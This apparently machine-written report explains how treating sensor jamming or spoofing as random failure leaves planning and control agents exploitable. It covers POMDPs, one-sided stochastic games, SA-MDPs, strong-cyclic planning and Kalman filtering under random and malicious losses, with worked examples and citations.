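# Mistaking sensor attacks for random failures: how exploitable the mistake is, and what worst-case control theory predicts

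## How do models of a failing sensor and an attacked sensor differ?

An automated system that acts on sensor readings needs a model of why readings go missing or are wrong. A stochastic model assumes that bad readings occur at random with a known probability, while a worst-case model assumes that an attacker chooses them. A system that assumes random failures is vulnerable when an attacker chooses the failures.

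Satellite positioning provides everyday examples. GPS interference forced a Finnair plane to abandon its first approach to Kuopio, Finland, though it still landed on time after a change of runway, as Katola reports in *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves* (2026). In New Mexico, a medevac plane crashed into the Capitan Mountains at night after a nearby military jamming exercise knocked out its GPS, according to Iowa Public Radio's *How GPS jamming and drones are creating new threats for civilian aviation* (2026). Thieves on American highways have used false GPS signals to steal cargo bound for data centres, according to *Highway thieves are spoofing GPS to steal millions in data center-bound cargo* (2026) from the Resilient Navigation and Timing Foundation (RNTF), an advocacy group. Self-driving cars are exposed too, and European Space Agency work found big gaps in the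 trust and resilience of their positioning, according to RNTF's *ESA study* (2026).

People caused both the outage in New Mexico and the thefts on the highways, but the two call for different models. The people running a military exercise presumably don't time the jamming to one plane's altitude or its crew's intentions, so to the crew the outage behaves much like a random failure. A cargo thief, however, chooses the truck, the place and the false signal. A model has to capture whether failures depend on the victim's situation and plans, which matters much more than whether a person caused them.

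### Sensors that fail by chance

The standard stochastic model is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, build it from a set of states, a set of actions, a set of possible observations, and three functions. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a moves the world from state s to state s′. R(s, a) is the expected reward. O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observing o when action a has led to s′. The agent never sees the state. It keeps a belief b, a probability for each state, and revises it after every step:

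b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum gives the probability of each state after the action. The factor O then raises the weight of states in which the observation was likely and lowers the rest, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one. The Kalman filter performs the same update for quantities such as position and speed, using a normal distribution to represent the belief.

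Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of an agent in a corridor of four cells, with the goal in the third. The agent can move east or west. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the wrong way, and a move into a wall leaves the agent where it was. The other three cells look alike. If the agent starts by assigning probability one third to each of them, moves east and does not see the goal, its probabilities for the four cells become 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After a second move east without seeing the goal, they become 0.10, 0.164, 0 and 0.736. Not seeing the goal tells the agent a good deal about where it is, because it knows how likely it was to see the goal.

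In the simplest random-failure model, the corridor's goal sensor sometimes drops out and returns a blank. A POMDP treats the blank as one more observation, with its own column in O. If a blank is equally likely in every cell, its probability cancels in the belief update, so it carries no information and the belief stays at the prediction. After the first move east, a blank would leave the agent with probabilities of 0.067, 0.30, 0.333 and 0.30 across the cells, where 0.333 is the probability that it is on the goal. A more elaborate model can let the dropout rate vary by place, with more dropouts in tunnels than on open road. The modeler still fixes the probabilities in O in advance, and the agent's later decisions can't change them.

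### An opponent who chooses the readings

Suppose a driverless truck has narrowed its position to two identical-looking junctions, each with probability one half. The left turn leads to the depot at one junction, and the right turn does at the other. A correct turn earns 1 and a wrong turn earns 0. A satellite fix would identify the junction. If the fix fails one time in ten at both junctions, a failure leaves the truck's belief at one half each, so turning left is as good as turning right.

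Suppose an attacker with a jammer can see where the truck is. If the truck turns left whenever it has no fix, the best attack is to jam only at the right-turn junction, and if it turns right, the best attack is to jam only at the other one. Natural failures aside, the probability of losing the fix at the right-turn junction is therefore 1 against the first policy and 0 against the second, so no single number can go into that entry of O.

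For any one attack plan, the observation probabilities are defined and the problem is a POMDP (with a larger state if the plan depends on the past). But the attacker picks the plan after considering the policy, so changing the policy changes these probabilities. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, give this as their reason for not using a POMDP, and Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026), in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, repeat it. Measuring the dropout rate more carefully does not solve the problem, because the rate was measured under an earlier policy.

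The model that fits is a game. Horák, Bošanský and colleagues (2019), in *Compact Representation of Value Function in Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, define a one-sided partially observable stochastic game as follows. At each stage the agent picks an action a₁ and the opponent picks an action a₂ at the same time. The function T(o, s′ | s, a₁, a₂) then gives the joint probability of the agent's observation and the next state. The opponent sees the state and the whole course of play, and lacks only the action that the agent is about to take. Whatever the agent gains, the opponent loses. The agent's belief update now reads, up to the normalising constant:

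b′(s′) ∝ Σₛ Σ_a₂ b(s) π₂(a₂ | s) T(o, s′ | s, a₁, a₂)

The new term is π₂, the opponent's strategy. The agent needs it to compute a correct belief, but an opponent has no reason to disclose it. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025), which applies such games to network defence, includes the same term in the defender's update, where it is "assumed to be known". Game theory provides π₂ by solving for both strategies together. The agent looks for the policy with the best guarantee, and its update uses the attack that limits it to that guarantee as π₂.

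The one-sided game lets the opponent see everything, partly to keep the problem tractable. If neither side sees everything, each has to reason about the other's beliefs, then about beliefs about beliefs, and Horák and colleagues point out that the one-sided version avoids this regress. The other reason is caution. *Heuristic Search Value Iteration for One-Sided Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, by Horák, Bošanský and Pěchouček, seeks strategies that are robust against a worst-case opponent with perfect information. A real roadside jammer knows less, so a guarantee from the one-sided game still holds against that jammer but may be needlessly pessimistic. H-infinity control, the worst-case tradition in control engineering, similarly accepts possible pessimism in exchange for a guarantee.

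### Jamming, spoofing and the attacker's limits

Jamming blocks a reading, and the agent knows that the reading is missing. Spoofing replaces a reading with a false one that looks valid. Kulkarni, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Qualitative Planning in Imperfect Information Games with Active Sensing*, study jamming. An agent that mistakes jamming for random failure can fail at a task it believes it is certain to complete. Their model shows what each kind of attack does to the agent's belief, which is the set of states it considers still possible. Each sensor reports whether the state lies in the region it covers. A jammed sensor returns a question mark, which the agent skips.

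In their example, the agent has moved and could be in s₀, s₁ or s₂. It queries two sensors, one covering s₀ and s₁ and the other covering s₁ and s₂. Suppose the true state is s₁. If both sensors work, they both report yes, which leaves only s₁. If the attacker jams the first, the agent is left with s₁ and s₂, which call for opposite actions. An attacker able to spoof could do worse by making the first sensor report a false "no". The agent would then conclude that it is in s₂ and confidently take the action that is unsafe in s₁.

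So jamming leaves the set of possible states too wide, but unlike spoofing, it can't exclude the true state. Jamming can still make the probabilities assigned to those states wrong. The truck that loses its fix correctly counts both junctions as possible, but it gives each a probability of one half, which is badly wrong if someone jams at only one of them.

Any useful model also has to limit the attacker. An attacker who can replace every reading with anything can send the same reading forever, and the agent can then do no better than act without its sensors. Kulkarni and colleagues limit which sensors the attacker can reach. In the example above, each attack jams one of three sensors, and a fourth is out of reach. Zhang and colleagues describe earlier work that limits how often attacks can come, letting the adversary strike at only some of the time steps. They themselves limit how much a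 reading can change, reasoning that a false reading should stay near the true one, as it would with a bounded measurement error. Such limits, together with what the attacker knows and wants, make up the agent's threat model. The threat model can be wrong, and an agent built to withstand position errors of five metres has no guarantee against errors of fifty metres.

### What a learned policy assumes

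Most experiments on learned policies use the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP), which Zhang and colleagues introduced. It adds a set B(s) for every state s to an ordinary decision process with states, actions, rewards, transition probabilities and a discount factor γ. When the true state is s, the adversary shows the agent some state from B(s). The agent acts on what it sees, but the next state depends on that action and the true s. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a car that plans its route from an inaccurate GPS position and may drive into a wall. The definition contains no blank reading, so it describes spoofing; covering jamming requires adding a symbol for "missing". In the robust decision processes that Grand-Clément (2026) surveys in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, the uncertainty is instead in the transition probabilities.

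In the SA-MDP, the adversary moves first and the agent responds. Kaplowitz and colleagues prove that any SA-MDP can nevertheless be converted into an equivalent one-sided game with some restrictions on who may act when. They split each time step in two. The adversary chooses the reading in the first half and the agent acts in the second, while the other player has only a dummy move. They discount by √γ per half-step and scale up the rewards to match, which leaves the total return unchanged. Results about the games therefore apply to the model behind the experiments, at least for agents that play the game well.

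A trained network can act as if sensor failures were random even if it contains no explicit model of them. A planner stores its observation probabilities in a table O, which an engineer can read. A policy trained by reinforcement learning (trial, error and reward) is usually a neural network that maps readings to actions, and it need not contain such a table. The random-failure model enters through the training. Suppose the trainer blanks each reading with probability 0.1, independently of the state and of anything the network does, and adjusts the network to raise its average return. A POMDP planner with 0.1 written into O would maximise the same average. A network that scores well on this average will therefore behave as though blanks were accidents. Here, saying that the network "assumes" random failure means only that it was trained this way. The same applies if the trainer adds independent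 noise to the readings instead of blanking them.

This shorthand is only approximate. Training seldom reaches the optimum, and small changes to a network's input can make it fail for reasons largely unrelated to how its trainer modelled sensor failure. The network may also lack memory, and so be unable to keep a belief at all. A collapse under attack is therefore weak evidence about the failure model until someone compares the network with another that differs only in having trained against an attacker.

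### Three values and the split of the loss

An agent is naive here if its policy is the best one under the random-failure model or was learned by training under that model. Three numbers describe its position.

The believed value is the return that the naive policy earns on average when failures really are random. For a planner this is its own forecast; for a network it is the average return under training conditions. The attacked value is the return of the same policy against the attack that is worst for it, among those the threat model allows. The game value is the best return that any policy can guarantee against every allowed attack, including policies that remember past readings. The total loss then splits in two:

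believed − attacked = (believed − game) + (game − attacked)

The first bracket is the loss from facing an opponent, which no policy can guarantee to recover. The second is the loss from using the wrong model, or the "cost of unawareness". Kulkarni and colleagues use that phrase for the yes-or-no question of whether an attacker can win from positions that the naive agent counts as safe. Measured as a quantity, it is never negative, because the game value is a maximum over a set of policies that includes the naive one. The first bracket is also non-negative, provided the attacker could imitate random failure. If natural dropouts are more frequent than the attacker's budget allows, that condition fails and the first bracket can be negative.

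To illustrate the split, suppose that before reaching the junctions the truck could choose a slower road with good landmarks. That road needs no satellite fix and gives a certain reward of 0.8. If fixes fail at random one time in ten, the direct road has an expected reward of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, so the naive truck takes it. An attacker who can jam the signal on every trip lowers that reward to 0.5. A truck that planned for the attacker would take the landmark road and still get 0.8. Without the landmark road, the naive truck would lose just as much to the attack, but no policy could do better.

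| | Believed value | Game value | Attacked value | Unavoidable loss | Cost of unawareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a landmark road | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Without one | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0 |

The fall from 0.95 to 0.50 is not enough to distinguish these two situations. Many demonstrations that an attack wrecks a policy report only this kind of overall fall, which is the left-hand side of the equation, and do not measure its parts.

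The second bracket is not always zero. Zhang and colleagues give a three-state example in which the policy that is optimal with honest readings earns nothing once an adversary swaps the states it sees. A policy that ignores the readings and acts at random still earns something, so the game value is above zero while the attacked value is zero. However, the policy that earns nothing is more naive than the truck's, since its model contains no sensor failure of any kind, and one constructed example is not enough to estimate the bracket's typical size.

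The game value also depends on the starting distribution. Zhang and colleagues showed that in some SA-MDPs no memoryless policy is best from every starting state, and Kaplowitz and colleagues have since shown that this can be true even when policies may use memory. They also prove that, for a given starting distribution and finitely many states and actions, a policy with the best guarantee exists, so the game value is well defined. Comparisons that allow only memoryless policies can underestimate both the game value and the loss from unawareness.

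Both bracketed terms matter to the truck's owner, but a better sensor model can reduce only the second. The rest of this report covers how large that second term gets, first for planned agents and then for learned ones.

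## Can an agent that takes jamming for chance lose a game it is sure it will win?

Yes, and a game with two doors shows how. The goal is behind the left or the right door with equal probability, and opening the wrong door ends the game. The agent can query a sensor that identifies the correct door or returns a blank. After a blank, the agent may wait and query again, as often as it likes. Reaching the goal earns 1 and every other outcome earns 0. The game is a variant of the "tiger problem" of Kaelbling and colleagues, in which the agent listens for a tiger behind one of two doors and hears it behind the wrong one 15% of the time. In this variant, the sensor never points to the wrong door.

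Suppose queries fail at random one time in ten, independently of each other. The probability of k blanks in a row is 0.1ᵏ, which approaches zero as k grows, so an agent that waits for a reading reaches the goal with probability one. Guessing would win only half the time. An agent that takes jamming for chance therefore waits. If an attacker jams every query, it waits forever and never reaches the goal, though it avoids the fatal door.

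The agent's believed value is 1, its attacked value is 0, and the game value is 1/2. Any agent can win half the time by guessing immediately, and no policy can guarantee more, because permanent jamming hides which door is right. So half of the loss is unavoidable, and the other half is due to unawareness.

The run of blanks doesn't change the naive agent's plan. As with the truck's missing fix, a blank leaves the belief at one half for each door. The agent assumes failures are independent, so even after fifty blanks it gives the next query a 90% chance of succeeding. It could become suspicious only if its model allowed for some other cause of blanks.

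### How much patience the loss requires

Mild impatience doesn't save the agent. Suppose the reward loses 1% of its value with each wait, which is a discount factor γ of 0.99. Let p be the failure rate and W the value that the naive agent assigns to waiting after a blank. The next query works with probability 1 − p and leads to a reward of 1. Otherwise the agent is back where it was:

W = γ[(1 − p) + pW], so W = γ(1 − p) / (1 − γp)

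For p = 0.1 this gives 0.989, compared with 0.5 from guessing. Waiting looks better than guessing until the failure rate reaches about 99%.

Reinforcement learning with random dropouts would push a network without memory to the same behaviour, because it has to respond to every blank in the same way and waiting earns the most in training. A network with memory could count the blanks and eventually guess, but training would not teach it to. A run of five blanks occurs in one game in 100,000, and a run of ten in one game in ten billion. Training almost certainly never included a run of ten, so the network's behaviour after one depends on how it happens to generalise.

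The loss is also easier to avoid than the example suggests. Suppose the agent must open a door after its tenth query, and ignore discounting. The naive policy is then to wait for a reading and guess if all ten queries come back blank. Under permanent jamming, that policy wins with probability 1/2, which is the game value, so the loss from unawareness disappears. It also disappears without a deadline if the agent guesses after a random 1% of its blanks, as a learner that keeps exploring might. That agent would win with probability 0.9994 against random failures and 1/2 against a permanent jammer.

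An agent can therefore lose everything only if it has unlimited time and refuses to take even small risks. An agent that plans to win with probability one meets both conditions, because even a rare guess would break its guarantee.

### The game that Kulkarni and colleagues studied

Kulkarni and colleagues study such agents in general. Their agent plans its moves and sensor queries together to reach a goal. When an attacker blocks a sensor, the agent attributes the failure to an unreliable network, and the attacker knows this. The researchers ask from which states the attacker can, with probability one, keep the agent from ever reaching the goal, even though the agent believes it will succeed with probability one.

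They call their model a reachability game with partially controllable observation functions, because the agent's query and the attacker's choice together determine what the agent observes. The same group later studied an agent that does plan for the attacker, and that paper, Udupa, Kulkarni and colleagues (2022), in *Synthesizing Attack-Aware Control and Active Sensing Strategies under Reactive Sensor Attacks*, sets out a round of such a game as follows:

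1. The agent picks a move a and a set σ of sensors to query.
2. The world moves from state s to a new state s′, with fixed probabilities.
3. The attacker sees s′ and the agent's choices, and picks a set β of sensors to block.
4. The agent receives the readings that the attacker didn't block, and knows which sensors are blocked.

The agent keeps a set B of states that it considers possible, and updates it after each round:

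B′ = Post(B, a) ∩ Obs(s′, σ, β)

Post(B, a) contains every state that move a could reach from a state in B. Obs(s′, σ, β) contains every state that fits the readings that got through. Blocking a reading can only make Obs larger, and Udupa and colleagues use this to prove that a jammer can't remove the true state from B.

This section is about whether the agent wins with probability one, rather than how likely it is to win, partly because of limits on what algorithms can compute. Chatterjee and Doyen (2011) point out in *Partial-Observation Stochastic Games* that no algorithm can decide in general whether an agent with partial observation can reach its goal with probability at least one half, even if it has no opponent. Algorithms can decide whether it can reach the goal with probability one, although the computing time may grow exponentially with the number of states.

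### What the agent believes it can win

The naive agent plans in a POMDP that has the same states, moves and sensors as the game but replaces the attacker with random failures that have fixed probabilities.

To find out where it can win with probability one, the agent needs to know only which states are possible, not how probable each one is. Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020), in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*, use this principle for POMDPs in general. If two beliefs give positive probability to the same states, the agent can win with probability one from both or from neither. The infinitely many beliefs therefore reduce to a finite graph of sets of states, with at most 2ⁿ sets for n states. An edge leads from one set to another if a possible move of the world, combined with a possible pattern of sensor failures, would turn the first set into the second. Kulkarni and colleagues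 build this kind of graph for the naive agent.

The agent's winning region then comes from a process of elimination:

1. Treat every set as a candidate.
2. At each candidate, allow only those choices of move and query whose every possible result is also a candidate.
3. Keep the candidates from which allowed choices give a positive probability of reaching the goal, and discard the others.
4. Repeat from step 2 until there is nothing left to discard.

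In the two-door game, the first pass removes the set {dead}, since nothing leads from there to the goal. Opening a door while the belief is {left, right} might lead to {dead}, so the next pass removes that choice. Waiting and querying leads to {left}, to {right} or back to {left, right}. From {left} the agent can safely open the left door, and from {right} the right one. So {left, right} remains, and waiting and querying is the only choice allowed there. In larger games, several choices may remain at the same set. The agent can then pick among them at random, which ensures that it eventually picks one that makes progress.

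It remains to show that the agent wins with probability one from every surviving set. From any of these sets, it reaches the goal within some fixed number of steps with probability at least r, for a fixed r > 0. If it doesn't, it is still in a surviving set and can try again. The probability that k attempts all fail is at most (1 − r)ᵏ, which tends to zero as k grows. This argument fails against an attacker, because it requires each attempt to succeed with probability at least r regardless of earlier failures, and a jammer can make every attempt fail.

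### What the attacker can do with the agent's confidence

An attacker who knows the agent's strategy can treat the agent as a predictable part of its environment rather than an opponent who might adapt. Kulkarni and colleagues therefore model the attacker's problem as an ordinary Markov decision process, in which each state pairs the true state of the world with the agent's current belief set. The attacker can track both because it sees the world and knows which readings the agent received. Its attacks change the belief set directly, but affect the world only through what the agent then does.

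For the two doors, the process has four pairs in which the game is still going on:

| True state and belief | Agent's choice | Result if jammed | Result if not jammed |
|---|---|---|---|
| left, {left, right} | wait and query | left, {left, right} | left, {left} |
| right, {left, right} | wait and query | right, {left, right} | right, {right} |
| left, {left} | open left door | goal | goal |
| right, {right} | open right door | goal | goal |

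The attacker needs a set of pairs in which it can keep the game forever, and elimination finds this set too. The procedure starts with every pair in which the agent hasn't reached the goal. It discards a pair if the agent's choice and the world's random move could together produce a situation in which no available attack leads to a remaining pair, and it repeats this until no more pairs can be discarded. In the table, the first pass discards the two pairs in which the agent knows the right door. The two pairs with the belief {left, right} remain because a jam returns the game to the same pair. The agent starts in one of these, so the attacker is certain to win.

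The attacker does this without ever pushing the agent out of the region where the agent expects to win. The agent's plan already allowed for every jam as a possible accident, so the agent still expects to win from each belief that results. The attacker wins only by stalling. An engineer who checked the log would find what looks like a very long run of bad luck, with no false belief about where the agent might be and no departure from the plan.

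An attacker can stall an agent without jamming every sensor. Suppose a game has four states, s₀ to s₃, and three sensors. One sensor covers s₁, another covers s₀ and s₁, and the third covers s₂ and s₃. Only the first can tell s₀ from s₁, since each of the others gives the same reading in both states. An attacker who blocks the first sensor therefore keeps the agent from telling s₀ and s₁ apart, even if the other two sensors still work. Suppose also that s₀ and s₁ call for opposite moves, that a wrong move is fatal, and that the agent may wait. An agent that has narrowed its position to those two states will then keep querying, as it does at the two doors, and never reach the goal.

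Stalling fails if the agent can reach the goal by chance along a route that the attacker cannot jam. Suppose that, in the two-door game, the right door swings open by itself during one wait in a thousand. The agent then reaches the goal with probability one despite the jammer, after about 1,000 waits on average, so the attacker no longer wins by Kulkarni and colleagues' criterion. But with a discount factor of 0.99, the agent's value under attack is only about 0.09, whereas guessing immediately would give it 0.5. The agent still loses about 0.41 by being unaware of the attacker. The criterion also would not class a state as lost if the attacker stopped the agent nine times out of ten from there. It is therefore strong evidence of a serious loss when it classes a state as lost, but only weak evidence of safety when it does not.

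### Avoiding a bad state and reaching a good one

The naive agent in the two-door game correctly believed that it would never open the fatal door, but it was wrong to believe that it would reach the goal. In general, such an agent is right when it is sure it will avoid an outcome but can be wrong when it is sure it will reach a goal, provided that every attack available to the attacker in a round also has a positive probability of occurring as a random failure, regardless of what happened in earlier rounds.

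If an agent has exactly zero probability of reaching a bad state under random failures, no attack can bring it there, provided that each round's pattern of failures has at least some probability q > 0 of arising by chance. The agent sees the same readings whether an attacker or an accident removes the others, so it acts the same way in both cases. Any sequence of events that leads to the bad state in n rounds is therefore at least qⁿ times as probable under random failures as under the attack. With q = 0.1 and n = 20, that factor is 10⁻²⁰, which is tiny but not zero.

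This argument doesn't apply to never reaching the goal, because that takes infinitely many rounds. If failures are random, the agent is still waiting after n rounds with probability qⁿ, which tends to zero as n grows. An endless wait is then possible but has probability zero, so an agent that assumes random failures can ignore it, even though an attacker can cause it with probability one.

Chatterjee and Doyen state the formal basis for this contrast. Winning with probability one is the same as winning in every possible course of play when the aim is to stay out of bad states, but not when the aim is to reach a goal. Junges and colleagues likewise note in a footnote that an agent can reach its target with probability one even though some infinite paths never get there, as long as all such paths together have probability zero.

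The condition guarantees that a naive agent that is certain it will stay safe will also stay safe under attack. The two models agree completely on which bad states an agent can avoid only if the attacker can also produce every failure that chance can. Otherwise, an agent might be safe from a weak attacker but still be harmed by a random failure.

### The same distinction in planning

Researchers in automated planning distinguish strong plans from strong-cyclic plans by what they guarantee. Rodriguez, Bonet and colleagues (2021) describe both in *Flexible FOND Planning with Explicit Fairness Assumptions*, for agents that can see the state but can't predict the outcomes of their actions. A strong plan, which suits an adversarial environment, reaches the goal in a bounded number of steps whatever the outcomes. A strong-cyclic plan may keep retrying, and it reaches the goal if the environment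 is "fair", meaning that every possible outcome of a repeated action eventually occurs. If we replace states with belief sets, waiting for a reading at the two doors is a strong-cyclic plan but not a strong one.

Rodriguez and colleagues also observe that planners usually build the fairness assumption into the solver rather than stating it in the problem description. An engineer could therefore make the naive agent's mistake without specifying any failure probabilities, by running a strong-cyclic planner on a problem that contains an attacker. The planner from Rodriguez and colleagues takes the fairness assumptions as an explicit input. If the engineer doesn't declare the sensor query fair, waiting no longer counts as a solution to the two-door game.

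A jammer that has to rest from time to time, perhaps to save its battery, would be harmless at the two doors, because a single reading is enough. In general, whether such a jammer is harmless depends on the goal, as Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin (2019) show in *Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning on Nondeterministic Domains*. They compare truly random outcomes with the weaker assumption that if the agent takes an action in some state infinitely often, every possible outcome also occurs infinitely often. The two assumptions are equivalent for goals of reaching a certain state, but they can differ for goals that concern the order of events.

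Suppose the agent needs readings from two queries in a row before it can trust them. If one query in ten failed at random, the agent would soon get two in a row. A jammer that blocks every other query lets infinitely many readings through, but the agent never gets two in a row. So limiting how long each jam can last may not restore the naive agent's guarantee, because the timing of the gaps also matters.

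### When the safety guarantee fails too

The guarantee on avoiding bad states covers only the failures that the agent considers possible. Suppose a car's planner assumes that the car never loses its position fix for more than three steps in a row. It may then decide that driving blind for three steps is perfectly safe, since the fix will return before the next bend. A jammer who blocks the signal for a fourth step can put the car into the wall. The planner gave four missed fixes in a row a probability of zero, so the argument about qⁿ doesn't apply.

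Spoofing often breaks the condition in the same way. If the agent in the two-door game assumes that its sensor may go blank but never points to the wrong door, an attacker who can fake a reading will kill it. If its model gives false readings even a small probability, the only plan it can find that is certain to avoid the fatal door is never to open a door. The agent then recognizes that opening a door is risky, although it may still badly underestimate the risk.

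The guarantee also requires the probability of losing to be exactly zero, but engineers usually accept a very small one. Suppose a robot falls off a ledge only if six readings in a row go missing. If each reading fails independently with probability one in ten, six particular readings all fail with probability one in a million, which might satisfy a safety standard. A jammer can block all six every time. Approximate planners can have the same problem if they discard very unlikely states to save computing time, because an attacker may aim for a state that random failures would almost never produce.

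Even where the guarantee holds, the two models can predict different returns for the agent. A patrol robot that stops whenever it loses its position will never drive off a ledge, whether the failures are random or caused by an attacker. But it works 90% of the time under random failures and not at all under permanent jamming.

### From this planner to other agents

Kulkarni and colleagues' result applies exactly only if the agent follows its plan indefinitely and knows which moves are possible, but the agent doesn't need accurate probabilities. Junges and colleagues stress that the winning region depends only on the graph of possible transitions, so an error in an estimated failure rate matters only if it leads the agent to treat a possible event as impossible or the reverse. The naive agent at the doors would wait whether the measured failure rate was 1% or 50%.

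A reinforcement learning agent can inherit the planner's mistake through a "shield". Junges and colleagues compute shields from winning regions. The shield blocks any action that might take the agent out of the region and leaves it free to learn inside. Under mild assumptions, their shielded agent never visits an unsafe state and reaches its target with probability one. They didn't test shields against jamming, but the argument above predicts that an agent whose shield was computed under the random-failure model might never reach its target. It would still stay out of unsafe states, as long as the model allows for every possible jam. At the two doors, the shield would forbid the agent to open either door before a reading arrived, which rules out the occasional random guess that could have got an unshielded learner to its target. The result is a reason to check unshielded learners for stalling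 too, but only experiments can show whether it occurs.

The attacker in this analysis sees the true state and knows the agent's strategy, so an agent that loses to it might still beat a jammer who knows less. This matters more in some games than others. Permanent jamming at the two doors requires no information, only enough power to continue. But an attacker that can block only one sensor at a time in a network may need to know the state and the agent's belief to choose the right one.

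Kulkarni and colleagues prove that an agent that is sure it will win can be certain to lose, and their algorithm finds the states where this happens in a given model. They don't measure how common such states are in realistic sensor networks. The states are more likely when the goal has no deadline, and when the agent needs information it can get only through sensors the attacker can reach. A designer can check for both conditions before computing anything.

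## How much more harm does an attacker do than chance with the same budget?

The jammer at the two doors could block every query, which random failures would almost never do. But most jammers have limited power or want to stay hidden, so a fairer comparison holds the attacker and random failures to the same budget, such as the same average number of lost readings or the same size of error. The attacker still has an advantage because it can choose when a failure happens, the direction of a false reading and, if it knows enough, which readings get through.

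The calculations below keep the agent's policy fixed, so they don't show how much of the harm a better policy would avoid.

### Choosing the moment

Suppose a drone's mission has 100 steps and fails only if the drone has no sensor reading at the step when it picks its landing spot. If readings fail at random 1% of the time, the drone loses one reading per mission on average, and 1% of missions fail. An attacker who can make one reading fail per mission, and who knows which step matters, ruins every mission, 100 times as many as chance does. The difference comes entirely from knowing the step, because an attacker who had to guess would also ruin 1% of missions.

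Backups help more against chance than against an attacker. If the mission fails only when two particular readings both fail, random failures ruin one mission in 10,000. An attacker with a strict limit of one failure per mission can't ruin any. But if the limit is an average of one, the attacker can do nothing on one mission and cause two failures on the next, ruining half of all missions. The backup halves the harm from the attacker but cuts the harm from chance by a factor of 100, so the attacker now ruins 5,000 times as many missions as chance does, up from 100 times as many without the backup.

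The same thing happens with two radio links that carry the same reading. If each link fails independently 10% of the time, both are down 1% of the time. An attacker who blocks each link 10% of the time can block them at the same moments, so both are down 10% of the time, as often as a single link would be. In *A Probabilistic Characterization of Random and Malicious Communication Failures*, Cetinkaya, Ishii and Hayakawa (2017) derive limits on a network's overall failure ratio that hold under coordinated attacks like this, and tighter limits for links that fail independently at random.

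Timing also matters because errors can grow while readings are missing. Suppose a Kalman filter tracks a single unstable quantity, and any error in its estimate doubles at each step without a reading. The error variance then quadruples with each miss, so five misses in a row multiply it by 4⁵ = 1,024. If 5% of readings go missing at random, the probability that a given five consecutive readings are all missing is 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million. A jammer with the same 5% budget can block five readings in every 100 steps and can choose five in a row.

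To see what the grouping does, suppose that each reading that arrives resets the variance to 1 and each miss multiplies it by four. This ignores the new noise that enters at each step.

| Five misses per 100 steps | Average variance | Highest variance |
|---|---|---|
| At random (five on average) | 1.19 | usually 4 |
| Chosen, all far apart | 1.15 | 4 |
| Chosen, all in a row | 14.6 | 1,024 |

Random misses produce a run of five after about 3.4 million steps on average. At ten readings per second that is about four days, so a system that operates for months has to survive such runs even without an attacker. But a random run is unlikely to happen just as a vehicle is passing a wall.

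### How many lost readings can a control system survive?

Control theorists have worked out how many lost readings a system can survive, but the answer depends on how they define survival. In *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues (2004) assume that each reading arrives independently with probability λ, and ask whether the expected error variance stays finite, a condition called mean-square stability.

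The simplified model from the table shows where their threshold comes from. Let a be the factor by which an error grows in one step, so the variance grows by a². The probability that exactly the last k readings are missing is λ(1 − λ)ᵏ, and the variance is then a²ᵏ. The expected variance is the sum over all k:

λ · Σₖ [(1 − λ)a²]ᵏ

The sum is finite only if (1 − λ)a² is below 1, so λ must exceed 1 − 1/a². Sinopoli and colleagues prove that this critical arrival rate also holds for the full scalar filter with noise. If errors double at each step, more than 75% of readings must arrive. If they grow by a factor of 1.25, just over 36% is enough. In their simulation of the second case, the error changed dramatically between arrival rates of 0.3 and 0.4, growing uncontrollably at the lower rate.

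For a system with several quantities, the same formula gives a lower bound on the critical rate, where a is the growth factor of the fastest-growing part. The bound is exact if only one part of the system is unstable. *Kalman Filtering over Gilbert-Elliott Channels* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2014) summarises later work that extends this result to a much wider class of systems.

The critical rate depends on the losses being independent. Wu and colleagues study a channel that fails in bursts. At each step, a working channel breaks down with probability p and a failed one recovers with probability q. For a scalar system, their stability condition becomes a²(1 − q) < 1, which doesn't depend on p. Suppose errors double at each step (a = 2), the channel breaks down once in 1,000 working steps, and it recovers with probability one half. The channel loses only 0.2% of readings, yet the expected variance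 grows without limit because 4 × 0.5 is more than 1. If losses were independent, the same filter could lose 20% of its readings and stay stable. So even without an attacker, the average loss rate doesn't determine whether the expected error stays finite.

*Networked Control under Random and Malicious Packet Losses* (Cetinkaya, Ishii and Hayakawa, 2016) considers random losses and attacks together. The controller receives measurements and sends back commands over a network, and a failed exchange leaves the system without a command. The attacker can hit any of the first k exchanges, up to a total of κ + k/τ, where κ is an initial allowance and 1/τ is the long-run share. The stability criterion is almost-sure stability, which requires the state to settle to zero with probability one.

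Suppose a successful exchange multiplies the squared size of the state by at most β, which is below 1, and a failed one multiplies it by at most φ, which is 1 or more. If the long-run share of failures is at most ρ, the state settles to zero whenever

(1 − ρ) ln β + ρ ln φ < 0

In one example, the state doubles without a command and shrinks to a quarter with one. One success undoes two failures, so the system is stable as long as fewer than two thirds of exchanges fail. The order of the failures doesn't matter, because multiplying the same factors in any order gives the same product. Judged by stability alone, the attacker gains nothing from timing the failures, and limiting their average rate is enough to keep the system stable.

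Order can matter when the state has several parts, since a failure may do more damage in some configurations than in others. The inequality still gives a guarantee, because β and φ cover the worst configuration, but it may be too conservative. *Analysis of Stochastic Switched Systems with Application to Networked Control* (Cetinkaya, Ishii and Hayakawa, 2017) gives a less conservative result by using linear programming to find the worst pattern of switches that the average limits allow.

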